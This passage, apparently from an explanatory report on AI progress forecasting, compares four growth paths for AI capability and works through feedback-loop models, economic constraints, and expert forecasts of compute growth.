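Depending on which assumptions hold, the same starting point leads to four different paths.

| Path | Index points gained per year | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Shrink towards zero | Chip supply stops multiplying, and algorithms cannot advance far without it |
| Steady growth | Stay about the same | Compute and algorithmic efficiency keep multiplying by constant factors, and the feedback loops add up to less than 1 |
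| A spurt that ends | Rise, then fall back | The loops exceed 1 until some other input runs short or the remaining ideas get too hard |
| Sustained acceleration | Keep rising | The loops exceed 1 and stay there as each new bottleneck appears |

Steady growth describes the years up to 2025 reasonably well, but it is the hardest path to sustain because investment must keep growing far faster than the economy. Within about a decade, it has to turn into one of the other paths. If algorithms advance independently of new chips, growth would slow to a steady rate of around 9 or 10 points a year. It would level off completely only if algorithms depended almost entirely on new chips, and there is little evidence that they do.

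Burtsev shows how a spurt can end even with plenty of chips. In his model, further progress gets harder as capability x approaches the limit of the current way of building AI, which he sets at 1. With his default settings, the rate at which it gets harder is 2 / (1 − x). Suppose the research gain from better AI is constant at 3 and none of it is lost. The reproduction number is then

R = 3(1 − x) / 2

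R starts at 1.5, so each improvement leads to a larger one. It falls to 1 when capability is a third of the way to the limit, and to 0.75 at the halfway point. Once R is below 1, capability continues to rise, but each improvement leads to a smaller one. A new design could raise the limit and start another spurt of growth.

The economic loop could produce its own spurt. At present AI revenue can grow quickly by taking spending from elsewhere, and judging by the rough sum of 1.4, this may be enough to speed up progress. It would stop being enough once AI companies took a large share of the economy, unless their products were by then making the whole economy grow faster.

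For acceleration to last, AI would also have to relieve shortages outside the laboratory by designing better chips, speeding up the construction of factories and power plants, and raising economic output enough to pay for them. Davidson and colleagues find that if software research is fully automated, other fields need only a little automation. Their simulation is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for the six-year figure, because a chip factory ordered today will take three years to start producing.

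In August 2025, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, experts in a METR forecasting study gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8 percent. On the slope used above, a tripling would mean about 45 index points a year. The forecasters were not asked how long that pace would last, so a tripling could be either a spurt or sustained acceleration.
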